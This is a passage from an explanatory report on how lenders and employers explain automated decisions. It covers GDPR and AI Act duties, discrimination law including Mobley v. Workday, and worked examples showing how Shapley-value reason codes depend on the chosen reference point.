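In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed amending the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. It wanted to replace Article 22's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. Under the proposal, a company could have treated an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

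Member state governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, left this rewrite out of their first compromise draft. The network European Digital Rights (EDRi) welcomed the draft in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) but still wanted the EU to reject the whole package. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's summary in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers pseudonymised data, AI training and cookies but mentions no change to Article 22, which suggests that the rewrite is still excluded.

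None of this is law yet. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, after which the two sides will negotiate. The Parliament could bring the rewrite back. Until they agree, Article 22 and the Court's interpretation of Article 15 continue to apply.

### Which explanation methods fit the AI Act

A company that must explain a complex model has to choose the method itself, because none of these laws specifies one. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to rank the available methods. They reviewed 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods and selected the ten that were cited in at least ten surveys. All ten are post-hoc and work with many kinds of model.

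A legal expert among the three authors then read the act and worked out which properties an explanation needs. They concluded that an explanation under Article 86 must name only factors that influenced the output, must not omit relevant ones, must be short, and must stay stable when the person's data change slightly. They treated resistance to deliberate manipulation as a partial requirement and did not think Article 86 requires a complete account of the model's reasoning.

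The researchers scored each method from 1 to 5 on each property, using published studies. ChatGPT produced the initial scores, and the researchers revised every one. They grouped the properties under faithfulness, robustness and complexity (which means brevity for Article 86), averaged the scores within each group, and weighted the groups equally. A partial requirement counted half as much as a mandatory one. The table shows the results of their scores and formula for Article 86, on a scale where 1 is best.

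| Method | How it explains one decision | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Divides the output among the inputs using Shapley values | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | Finds a short if-then rule that nearly always gives the same output | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | Builds a set of rules guided by Shapley values | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
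| CEM | Finds the smallest set of features that supports or would change the output | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | Generates several counterfactuals | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | Fits a simple model to outputs for similar cases | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP ranks first because it received full marks for faithfulness. A Shapley value is an input's average effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. DiCE, which produces the kind of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested, ties for third. It scored only 1 out of 5 for stability because running the software again can produce different counterfactuals. An applicant who asked twice might receive different but correct advice each time.

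Anchors' second place shows a problem with the formula. Anchors also scored only 1 out of 5 for stability, which Sovrano and colleagues consider mandatory, but its short rules raised its average. A court would probably not reason this way, since a company cannot usually excuse breaching one requirement by doing especially well on another. Sovrano and colleagues varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 and the ranking held, but this did not test the equal weighting of the three groups or the scores themselves, which are judgments about methods in general. They did not test any method on a lender's model, and they warn that a high score does not prove compliance.

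SHAP's full marks for faithfulness are also open to question, because they apply to exact Shapley values. The common approximations can be less faithful, according to the paper that gives the scores. Fresz and colleagues are more pessimistic, saying that SHAP and LIME do not necessarily describe the model correctly. They conclude that existing methods do not fully satisfy any of the areas of European law they studied, and that correctness is a particular weakness. They suggest running several methods to catch errors, but know of no established way to tell which is right when the methods disagree. SHAP's score of 4 out of 5 for resisting manipulation also seems too high, because the deceptive model described earlier, which Slack and colleagues built in 2020, fooled both SHAP and LIME.

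### Fines for unexplained refusals

A company that violates people's rights under Article 15 or 22 can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €40 million, far above the $500,000 cap on punitive damages in a US class action under ECOA. People harmed by a violation can also sue for compensation.

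Actual fines have been much smaller. In May 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 over a credit card application that an algorithm had refused. The customer had a high regular income and a good score from SCHUFA, so he doubted the result and asked for the reasons. The bank gave him only general information about its scoring process and would not tell him why it considered him a poor risk. The authority found that without reasons specific to his case, he could not meaningfully contest the decision. So even before the Court of Justice ruled on the question, the Berlin authority did not accept a standard description of the system, which might have been enough under Wachter and colleagues' reading of the GDPR.

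Hamburg's authority imposed a larger fine of €492,000 on a financial company in 2025. The company had automatically refused credit cards to several customers despite their good credit standing, and did not give them adequate information when they asked why.

Both companies got into trouble for saying too little. An authority can establish that from the correspondence alone, by checking whether the letters give specific reasons. To show that specific reasons are false, it would need the model, the applicant's data and someone able to rerun the calculation.

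## Discrimination law: when a missing or false reason becomes evidence

Someone who sues for discrimination can demand internal records that a company would rarely show to a customer asking for an explanation, and can use the company's stated reasons against it. US law recognises two main kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that harms a protected group more than others without adequate justification. A false reason matters most in disparate treatment cases, because it can help prove intent. Disparate impact claims give companies a reason to study how their models affect whole groups.

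### How a false reason helps prove intent

Few employers admit to discriminating, so US courts let claimants prove it indirectly. The usual method comes from the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*. McDonnell Douglas, an aircraft maker, had laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist. When it later advertised for mechanics, it rejected him, citing his part in an illegal protest that blocked roads to its plant.

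Green first had to show that he belonged to a racial minority, that he had applied and was qualified, that the company had rejected him, and that it had kept looking for people with his qualifications. This showing is fairly easy to make and creates a presumption of discrimination. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for the rejection. If it does, the claimant can try to prove that the reason is a pretext, or cover, for discrimination. Green could have done so by showing that the company had rehired white workers who had behaved similarly.

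At the second step, the employer must produce evidence of its reason but need not persuade the court that the reason is true. An employer that offers no reason loses if the court believes the claimant's initial evidence. The Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981) that the reason must be clear and specific enough for the claimant to contest. "The model gave him a low score" would probably not be specific enough, because it gives the claimant almost nothing to argue with.

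In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a jury may infer discrimination from the employee's initial showing and the falsity of the employer's reason. The company had fired Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old supervisor, supposedly for keeping inaccurate attendance records. Reeves produced evidence that his records were accurate, and a jury found age discrimination. An appeals court overturned the verdict because it thought he needed more evidence that his age was the reason, but the Supreme Court restored it.

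The jury doesn't have to draw that inference, and the claimant must still persuade jurors that discrimination was the real reason. Reeves also had evidence that a manager had made insulting remarks about his age.

Courts often follow similar steps in credit cases. In *Latimore v. Citibank* (1998), however, a federal appeals court refused to apply the employment test because borrowers do not usually compete for one loan the way applicants compete for one job. In that court, a borrower who is denied a loan needs some other evidence that the lender treated her worse than it would have treated someone else.

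### When software gets the reason wrong

Suppose a lender's model rejects a 61-year-old woman's application because of how she uses her credit cards, but faulty explanation software prints "insufficient length of employment" on the notice. She has worked for the same company for 22 years. She learns that the lender approved a younger man with a similar file who had changed jobs a year earlier.

She can make an initial showing of age discrimination, and her employment record disproves the stated reason. The lender has to admit that its notice was wrong and that the real reason was her card use. Courts often treat a change of reason as further evidence of pretext. The lender has also conceded a breach of Regulation B.

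Nobody in this example meant to discriminate, and the lender may still win. But to win, it needs a convincing account of how the model reached the refusal and why the software printed a different reason. If it cannot explain its model, it will struggle to show that the mistake was innocent.

Many appeals courts also ask whether the employer honestly believed its reason, even if the reason was mistaken. This test protects a manager who fires someone because of an incorrect report. The test seems to fit less well when software produced the reason after the refusal, because nobody acted on that reason when making the decision.

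The woman could disprove the notice only because it conflicted with something she knew about herself. If it had blamed "too many recent inquiries" and she had made several, she would probably have believed it, even if the inquiries had barely affected her score. Companies therefore face more risk under pretext law when they give obviously false reasons than when they cite true facts that had little to do with the decision. To show that a true fact had little effect, a claimant usually has to reach discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant records.

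### Danfoss, Meister and the burden of proof in Europe

European law goes further and can shift the burden of proof to the company. The Danish manufacturer Danfoss paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage but added individual supplements for flexibility, training and seniority. Employees could not tell how the company applied these criteria to them. Their union compared the pay of 157 workers and found the men earned 6.85% more on average than the women.

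In a 1989 case against the employer Danfoss (case 109/88), the Court of Justice ruled that when a pay system totally lacks transparency and women's average pay is lower than men's across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. The Court expected this to force employers to make their pay systems transparent, since Danfoss could defend itself only by showing how it had applied its criteria. The EU's 2023 directive on pay transparency includes a similar rule for employers that fail to meet its disclosure duties.

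A company that ranks workers with a model it can't explain is in much the same position as Danfoss. But the claimant needs figures for a large group, and a single rejected applicant rarely has them.

Galina Meister, a systems engineer of Russian origin born in 1961, had no such figures. The German company Speech Design twice rejected her for a software job without an interview. It gave no reasons and would not tell her whether it had hired anyone else. She sued for discrimination based on sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked to see the successful candidate's file.

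The Court of Justice held in 2012 (case C-415/10) that EU discrimination law gave her no right to that information. But a national court could count a refusal to disclose any information among the facts that create a presumption of discrimination, which the employer would then have to disprove. The Court pointed to other relevant facts, including that Speech Design had not disputed her qualifications. Germany's Federal Labour Court still rejected her claim in 2013, so a refusal to disclose is weak evidence on its own.

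EU directives apply the same shifting burden to race and sex discrimination in services offered to the public, including loans. The rights of access described in the previous section now let applicants ask for information that Meister could not get, and a company that ignores the request may face a discrimination claim as well as a fine.

### How disparate impact makes a company study its model

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high school diploma and passing scores on two tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white workers, and the company had not shown that they measured ability to do the jobs. The Court held that the requirements were illegal even if the company had not intended to discriminate.

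Under the current employment statute, a claimant must identify a practice that causes a disparity. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would have met its needs. An employer can't defeat a claim by using a process whose elements cannot be separated for analysis, because the claimant may then challenge the whole process as one practice.

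Regulation B contained a similar test for lenders until July 2026. Under its commentary, which NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* reproduces, the test was whether a practice met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably achieve as well by means with a less disparate impact.

A hypothetical lender's model approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants. The Black approval rate is 70% of the white rate, below the 80% that US agencies use as a warning level in hiring. The lender finds that time at the current address accounts for much of the gap but barely helps predict default. It retrains the model without that input. The new model is almost as accurate, and its approval rates are 58% and 48%, a ratio of 83%. If the lender had not looked for the cause of the gap, a claimant's expert might have found the same alternative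 and presented it in court.

A lender could also find this alternative without understanding either model, by training many versions and comparing their approval rates and accuracy. CFPB examiners reported in January 2025 that they had done something similar, using open-source software to build alternatives to some credit card lenders' models. Their early results suggested these alternatives could be less discriminatory. Explanation matters more when a lender has to defend an input, because the lender must say what the input contributes and why the business needs it.

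That work concerns a gap between groups, so it does not necessarily improve the reasons given to individuals. The lender in the example might understand its approval gap well and still print the wrong reason on a notice.

There is some direct evidence that this kind of liability creates demand for explanation tools. SolasAI, which sells software that helps lenders detect, explain and reduce bias in their models, is one of four plaintiffs in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). The complaint alleges that SolasAI and another fair-lending consultancy have lost work since the CFPB moved to end disparate-impact liability. The plaintiffs must show that the change harmed them to be able to sue, so they have a motive to stress the loss, and they give no figure for it. Still, lost work is what one would expect if lenders had been buying the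 analysis mainly to protect themselves.

### The 2026 retreat in credit

The CFPB's rule of 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July, removed the disparate-impact test from Regulation B and added a statement that ECOA does not provide for such a test. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, but the CFPB adopted it largely unchanged.

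Under the CFPB's new commentary, a neutral criterion is still illegal if it serves as a proxy for a protected trait and a lender "designed or applied" it with the intention of helping or harming people on that basis. A proxy is a neutral fact, such as a postcode, that stands in for a trait such as race. For example, a lender breaks the law if it picks postcodes to avoid Black borrowers. If its model finds the same pattern by itself and nobody at the company has noticed, the lender probably does not break the law as the CFPB interprets it.

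The CFPB argued that this was the best reading of the statute's words and that it therefore did not need to consider the statute's purpose. The National Fair Housing Alliance answers that ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits, a phrase the Supreme Court used in *Griggs*. Two facts weaken this argument. The phrase comes from the Court's opinion, not from the section of the employment statute it was interpreting, and that section also covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" workers. The legislative history helps the plaintiffs more. A 1976 Senate report cited *Griggs* with approval, and Congress declined to pass bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination.

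The Alliance and its co-plaintiffs sued in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026, but did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case was pending. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments are scheduled to run until 12 January 2027. It expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court, whose majority may well side with the CFPB.

On 29 October the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit in federal court in Massachusetts. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes the suit as a challenge to the end of disparate-impact liability, a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, and new restrictions on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

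Private claimants can still argue that ECOA covers disparate impact. As NCLC points out, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. But ECOA's good-faith defence protects creditors who follow the rule, even if a court later strikes it down, so such claims look unpromising while the rule stands.

Lenders still have other reasons to test their models. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other loans secured on a home, allows disparate-impact claims. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but it can't overturn the Court's ruling. For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, liability now comes mainly from state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes, and Maryland added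 a ban on discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. The Massachusetts settlement with Earnest, described earlier, included disparate-impact allegations.

Someone refused a car loan in a state without such a law must now generally prove intent, and the reasons in her notice may be her best evidence. The retreat therefore weakens the incentive to study a model's effects on groups, but in credit cases it makes the truth of the reasons given to an individual relatively more important.

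### Mobley v. Workday

Disparate impact liability in employment rests on a statute, which an agency cannot rewrite. The most prominent case testing how it applies to AI is *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in San Francisco, which concerns software that many large employers use to handle job applications.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and that every employer had rejected him. Some rejections came within hours, as the radio station Dayton's BIN 1340 reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The plaintiffs take this as a sign that no person had reviewed the applications. They also allege that Workday trains its AI on data on employers' existing staff, so that it learns to prefer similar people. Workday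 disputes this and says its tools consider only qualifications.

Workday does not employ the people it screens, so Judge Rita Lin first had to decide whether it could be liable. She held that it was not an employment agency, because it did not recruit candidates for employers. But it could be the employers' agent, because it was plausible that they had delegated to it the traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. She dismissed the intentional discrimination claim, leaving the disparate impact claim.

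The case now also includes claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she let the California claims proceed even for applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly runs its screening tools from the state. In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age group. She is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

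To belong to the age group, people must show that Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday's main argument against the group is that there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Each employer decides whether to switch the AI features on. Workday adds that the plaintiffs reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

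That comparison shows that a rejection alone doesn't prove that AI was involved. It shows much less about whether the features disadvantage older applicants, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly have been rejected, whatever software the employer used. The data from discovery did not contain applicants' ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

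Unlike credit law, US employment law imposes no general duty to give reasons for a rejection. The applicants in *Mobley* did not learn whether software had scored them badly, or why. Although a company's silence could count against it in *Meister*, the lack of information in *Mobley* has so far helped the defendant.

### When an accurate explanation helps the claimant

A company that explains its model accurately may give a claimant the evidence she needs to identify the practice that harmed her, which she has to do to bring her claim. If a student lender tells a Black applicant that it marked her down because of the default rate among borrowers from her college, she has a reason to ask whether the measure penalises graduates of historically Black colleges. She would not have had that reason if the lender had given only a vague phrase such as "insufficient credit profile".

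Hiring software can pick up proxies that nobody chose, because it often learns from the profiles of existing employees, as KEYT reports in its coverage of the case. The journalist Hilke Schellmann describes a résumé-screening tool that gave more credit for baseball than for softball, which in the United States is more often a women's sport. An accurate explanation of that tool would be embarrassing and possibly expensive. One plaintiff in *Mobley* alleges that hiring algorithms can treat medical leave, or patterns typical of treatment and recovery, as signs of poor health. An accurate explanation of the scores from Workday's tools would support her claim if the tools do this, and would help Workday if they don't.

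What a company knows about its model can also be evidence of intent. The Supreme Court held in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, that knowing a policy will harm a group is not the same as adopting it for that purpose. But if a lender finds a proxy, records the finding and changes nothing, that record could help a claimant argue that the lender acted intentionally. The CFPB's new wording bans only intentional proxies, so a lender may face less legal risk if it never checks for them.

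Companies can reduce this risk by involving lawyers. In May 2026 a magistrate judge in *Mobley* ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, so the company did not have to hand it over. According to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, the judge relied on Workday's representations that its lawyers selected the data and that the tests served to give legal advice, not to run the business, and on the fact that Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator. Workday did not lose the privilege by mentioning in a fact sheet that it tests for bias. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's law firm advises other companies to put lawyers in charge of such tests.

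This arrangement lets a company study its model candidly and keep the results from the people the model rejected. It may also discourage the company from using what it learns, since tests done to improve the product would look more like ordinary business records. Workday has said publicly that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, but the plaintiffs cannot check this against the data.

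Even with this protection, a company generally cannot rely on favourable results in court while keeping the rest secret. The magistrate judge also ordered Workday to hand over the demographic reports on its own workforce that it files with the government, because Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring. The plaintiffs also wanted records of people who had applied for jobs with Workday's customers, but the judge found that Workday had no right to demand those records from the customers. The plaintiffs had asked customers for the data directly, and some had told them to get it from Workday.

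ECOA's privilege for lenders that test themselves covers only tests that create new information, such as sending in people who pose as borrowers. It does not cover statistical analysis of existing loan files, which a study of a scoring model usually involves. A lender that wants to keep such a study confidential must therefore rely on its lawyers, as Workday did.

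## How a model's score is turned into stated reasons

To explain a refusal, a lender's software compares the applicant's score with a reference score, usually that of an approved applicant or an average profile. It divides the gap between the two scores among the factors in the model and ranks the factors by their shares. It then matches the top few factors to reason codes, the standard phrases that lenders print in their notices.

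A small invented model shows how much these choices matter. It checks a credit card application for three problems: late payments (L), high use of existing cards (U) and a thin credit file (T), meaning one with little history. Each letter is 1 if the applicant has the problem and 0 if not.

score = 720 − 40L − 35U − 25T − 60UT

The last term takes off another 60 points when high card use and a thin file occur together, perhaps because heavy borrowing is riskier when someone has little record of repaying. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 660. An applicant with all three problems scores 560, so the lender refuses her. With a clean file she would have scored 720, so the lender has 160 lost points to explain.

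### Dividing up the lost points

The simplest method starts with the clean file and adds each problem separately. Late payments lower the score by 40 points, high card use by 35 and the thin file by 25. A notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and high card use. But these three effects account for only 100 of the 160 points lost. The other 60 come from the combination of high card use and a thin file, which the method misses because it never tests two problems together.

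In general terms, let s(S) be the score of a file that has the applicant's values for the factors in the set S and the reference point's values for all the others. The reference point's own score is s(∅), and the cost of changing factor i alone is

d(i) = s(∅) − s({i})

The Shapley value accounts for the missing points by adding the problems in every possible order and averaging the number of points each one takes off. In half of the orders, high card use comes before the thin file and lowers the score by 35 points. In the other half, it comes after and lowers the score by 95, so its average is 65. The thin file takes off 25 or 85 points, for an average of 55, and late payments always take off 40. These add up to 160. The notice now lists card use and the thin file, but not late payments, which the simpler method ranked first.

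The formula for n factors is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ s(S) − s(S ∪ {i}) ]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out factor i, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the factors in which exactly the factors in S come before i. With three factors, the fraction is 1/3 when S is empty or contains both other factors, and 1/6 when S contains one of them.

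Nair, Feng and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed this method for refusal notices in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). They started with a two-factor model, which has two routes from the refused file to the approved one, depending on which factor changes first. Each route can give a factor a different share, so they took the average. They showed that this average is a special case of the formula Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains of a cooperative game among its players.

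Their version, Baseline Shapley, uses one reference file, so the software only has to run the model on mixtures of two files. For n factors, that takes 2ⁿ runs, which is 8 for three factors and about a million for 20, the largest number of factors they describe as manageable. The better-known SHAP method averages over many possible values of the missing factors, which takes longer and often requires approximations.

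The main argument for Shapley values is that they account for the whole gap. Shapley also proved that his was the only division to satisfy several desirable conditions. But those conditions concern fair shares in a game, and meeting them doesn't ensure that a refused applicant learns what they most need to know. Splitting the 60-point penalty into 30 points each is still a convention, and it can hide how much fixing one problem would help, as in the example from Shanklin and colleagues.

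LIME, another common method, makes many altered copies of the applicant's file and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, usually giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and ranks the factors by their coefficients. In the example, giving equal weight to all eight possible files produces 65 for card use, 55 for the thin file and 40 for late payments, the same as the Shapley values. Using only the applicant's file and the three that differ from it in one factor produces 95, 85 and 40 for the same factors. Nair and colleagues think LIME is unsuitable for refusals when the refused and approved files are far apart, because a linear formula that fits the model near one file may not fit it near the other.

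### Choosing whom to compare the applicant with

The clean file is only one possible reference point. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, 2021), by researchers at the credit bureau Equifax, describes a similar choice, "points below maximum", as an industry standard. For each factor, the software takes the most points an applicant could earn and subtracts the points this applicant earned.

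They object to using the average score instead. If the average is 675 and a refused applicant scores 600, some factors will usually have lowered her score relative to the average and others raised it. In their view, comparing her with the average explains how she got 600 but not why the lender refused her.

Comparing an applicant with a perfect file has its own drawback, because lenders approve many people whose files are far from perfect. Suppose a scorecard gives up to 100 points for length of credit history and up to 60 for recent payments. Applicants who just pass average 60 points on history and 55 on payments. A refused applicant gets 50 and 25. Compared with the maximum, she lost 50 points on history and 35 on payments, so history is the main reason for the refusal. Compared with people who just passed, she is 10 points behind on history and 30 behind on payments, so the main reason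 is payments. The main reason depends on the reference point even though this model has no interactions between factors.

Nair and colleagues say that it is common to set the reference point at or near the maximum, but that a percentile such as the median is arguably more reasonable. They also consider using the approvable file closest to the applicant's, which would show her the smallest change she needs to make. But the boundary between approval and refusal is an estimate, and a lender might struggle to explain why it compared each customer with a different file. Nair and colleagues leave the choice open because their formula works with any reference point.

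The table shows the results of applying several methods to the applicant who scored 560. The last three rows compare her with approved applicants who each have one problem.

| Method | Late payments | High card use | Thin file | Total | Top two reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one problem to a clean file | 40 | 35 | 25 | 100 | Late payments, card use |
| Remove one problem from her file | 40 | 95 | 85 | 220 | Card use, thin file |
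| Shapley, against a clean file | 40 | 65 | 55 | 160 | Card use, thin file |
| Shapley, against late payments only (680) | 0 | 65 | 55 | 120 | Card use, thin file |
| Shapley, against high card use only (685) | 40 | 0 | 85 | 125 | Thin file, late payments |
| Shapley, against a thin file only (695) | 40 | 95 | 0 | 135 | Card use, late payments |

Every row describes the same model correctly, but each of the three problems comes first in at least one row, and all three possible pairs of reasons appear.

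A larger simulation suggests that this is not limited to tiny models. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) generated artificial credit files and explained 2,000 refusals by comparing each refused applicant with 50 who had narrowly passed. They chose the 50 first at random and then by similarity to the refused applicant, as measured by the model. Switching from the first method to the second changed the main reason in 32% of refusals. Replacing the lender's model with the true formula behind the simulated data changed it in only about 7%, so the choice of comparison group mattered more than the model's errors.

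In Sudjianto and Burakov's most extreme case of this kind, an applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of his available credit. Compared with a random group, who also used 53% on average, his card use hardly counted and overdue debt was the main reason. Compared with a similar group, who had all paid late too but used only 27% of their credit on average, card use became the main reason. They say that the mathematics cannot determine which group is the right comparison.

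### How the methods compare with Regulation B

Every pair in the table meets Regulation B's requirement that the stated reasons be factors the model actually scored. The regulation also forbids leaving out a principal reason, and that rule is harder to satisfy. The thin file accounts for 55 of the 160 lost points by one method, so a notice that omits it looks doubtful. Late payments account for 40 points by every method that compares her with someone who always paid on time. The lender could avoid the problem here by listing all three factors, but a lender whose model uses hundreds of factors has to leave some out.

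The official commentary allows two averages, one of which covers people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, but it does not define "slightly". In the example, the lowest possible passing score is 680, which people get when their only problem is late payments. If the lender counts anyone within 20 points of the pass mark, everyone in the comparison group has paid late, so the applicant's own late payments do not count against her, and card use ranks first among her reasons when the lender uses Shapley values.

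If the lender extends the range to 25 points, it adds people whose only problem is high card use. When the two groups are the same size, the thin file accounts for 70 points, card use for 32.5 and late payments for 20. Widening the range by five points has made the thin file the main reason. The change is this large because the model allows only eight different files, but the 32% in the simulation came from a choice within a single range.

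McBurnett and colleagues rule out any explanation that uses other consumers' data, which seems to exclude both methods listed in the commentary. A lender that measures points below the maximum must therefore argue either that its method is among the "various methods" the commentary allows, or that its results are "substantially similar" to those of a listed method, though the scorecard example shows that they can differ.

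The CFPB noted in a blog post, *Innovation spotlight*, that the two methods date from 1982 and that lenders may be unsure how they apply to AI models. It later labelled the post an incomplete description of the law, but the commentary still contains both methods. Barocas and colleagues doubt that lenders necessarily use either. They recommend that the law require lenders to disclose how they select their reasons. An applicant could then at least find out whether the lender had compared her with a perfect file or with people who narrowly passed.

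### From factors to phrases

After ranking the factors, the lender has to put them into words. Models often contain several measures of the same thing, so a notice can list overlapping reasons and leave out others. Nair and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with ten factors for 50,000 credit card customers. They set the cutoff at a 25% risk of default and used a strong reference profile with a 1.6% risk.

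One refused applicant had an 86% risk. Three measures of overdue debt accounted for 31%, 29% and 17% of the gap, and length of credit history for 27%. A notice with four reasons would have listed overdue debt three times. After related measures were combined, overdue debt accounted for 76% and credit history for 30%. The shares add up to more than 100% because other factors counted in the applicant's favour.

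Combining related measures into one factor makes the notice clearer but can hide what the applicant needs to know. Sudjianto and Burakov combined card balance, credit limit and the percentage of credit in use, because any two of them determine the third. If that factor ranks first, the lender still has to decide whether to write that the balance was too high, the limit too low or the percentage in use too high. An applicant might pay off debt in response to one of these reasons and ask for a higher limit in response to another.

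Some models also contain factors that no ordinary phrase describes. In a European loan model that McBurnett and colleagues studied, the top three reasons for one customer's low score each combined two variables: housing type with income, housing type with loan amount, and the customer's age with the age of their oldest contract. If the lender wrote only "income" for the first reason, it would leave out housing type.

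The 60-point penalty in the worked example raises the same difficulty. A lender that computes Shapley values against the clean file might give "proportion of available credit in use" and "length of credit history" as its reasons. The notice would name the right factors but would not tell the applicant that they lowered her score far more together than they would have separately. Regulation B does not require the lender to explain this.

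### What happens when the applicant follows the notice

Suppose the applicant addresses the first reason on that notice by paying down her cards. Her score rises to 655, and the lender refuses her again by five points. Fixing only the thin file would have brought her score to 645, and fixing only the late payments would have brought it to 600, so no single fix is enough. Fixing any two problems would bring her score to at least 680. She would therefore be approved if she fixed both problems listed on any of the notices in the table, but the lender does not have to state on the notice that she needs to fix both.

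Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, call this problem "reasons without recourse". In their example, which uses a public dataset, a model refused a person credit. SHAP's top four factors included age, which nobody can change, and credit use, which would not have led to approval at any level. The only two factors in the model that could have led to approval were monthly income and having multiple credit lines, and neither was in SHAP's top four.

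Cheon and colleagues propose ranking factors by responsiveness, the share of possible changes to one factor that would turn the refusal into an approval. In the worked example, all three factors have a responsiveness of zero. They show that this happens when either no change can help or the applicant must change several things at once. In the second case they suggest adding a warning, which would be useful in the worked example. When no change can help, they suggest that the company could withhold the explanation and alert its developers or a regulator. A US lender could not withhold it, because Regulation B entitles applicants to the reasons for a refusal even if they can do nothing about them.

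Counterfactual software looks for the smallest change to the file that would lead to approval. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell describe the ideal counterfactual as one that alters the values as little as possible. They add that several different counterfactuals will often be more informative than the closest one. In the worked example, the search finds three equally small changes, because fixing any two of the three problems is enough. The lender has to choose one or list all three.

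Real factors are harder to compare, because the software needs a rule for how much income is equivalent to a year in the same job. Barocas and colleagues point out that this rule is usually based on how widely each factor varies in the lender's data. One lender might treat a year in a job as equivalent to $5,000 of income and another might use $10,000, so they could give the same person different advice. Neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for her. The principal reasons approach has a similar problem, since it also requires a common scale to identify where an applicant is furthest behind. The points on a scorecard provide that scale, but they don't measure effort either.

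A counterfactual explanation tells an applicant what change would have led to approval, but it relies on assumptions that often fail outside the model. The advice may conflict with a person's other needs, as when a lender tells someone to stay longer in his job but he needs to leave it for better health insurance. The lender may also retrain its model before he finishes making the change. Wachter and colleagues therefore argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that anyone who makes the stated change gets the loan. That would protect applicants, but a lender would have to honour old advice even after learning that it led to bad loans.

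A lender could ask applicants which changes suit them, or let them try out changes in an online tool. Barocas and colleagues warn that tailoring the advice requires the lender to collect more private information, and that giving many answers could let someone reconstruct the model. They suggest a legal duty to give advice in the applicant's best interests, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. They also call for research into what people do after reading these explanations.

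### Models in which each factor pushes one way

Explanations are especially confusing when a factor helps some applicants and harms others. Sudjianto and Burakov built their simulation so that a short credit history lowered the risk of someone with high card use. As a result, when they compared the applicant with the overdue account to the random group, he lost points for his credit history, even though his oldest account was more than 24 years old. A notice that gave "length of credit history" as a reason would have been faithful to the model, but he would almost certainly have misread it.

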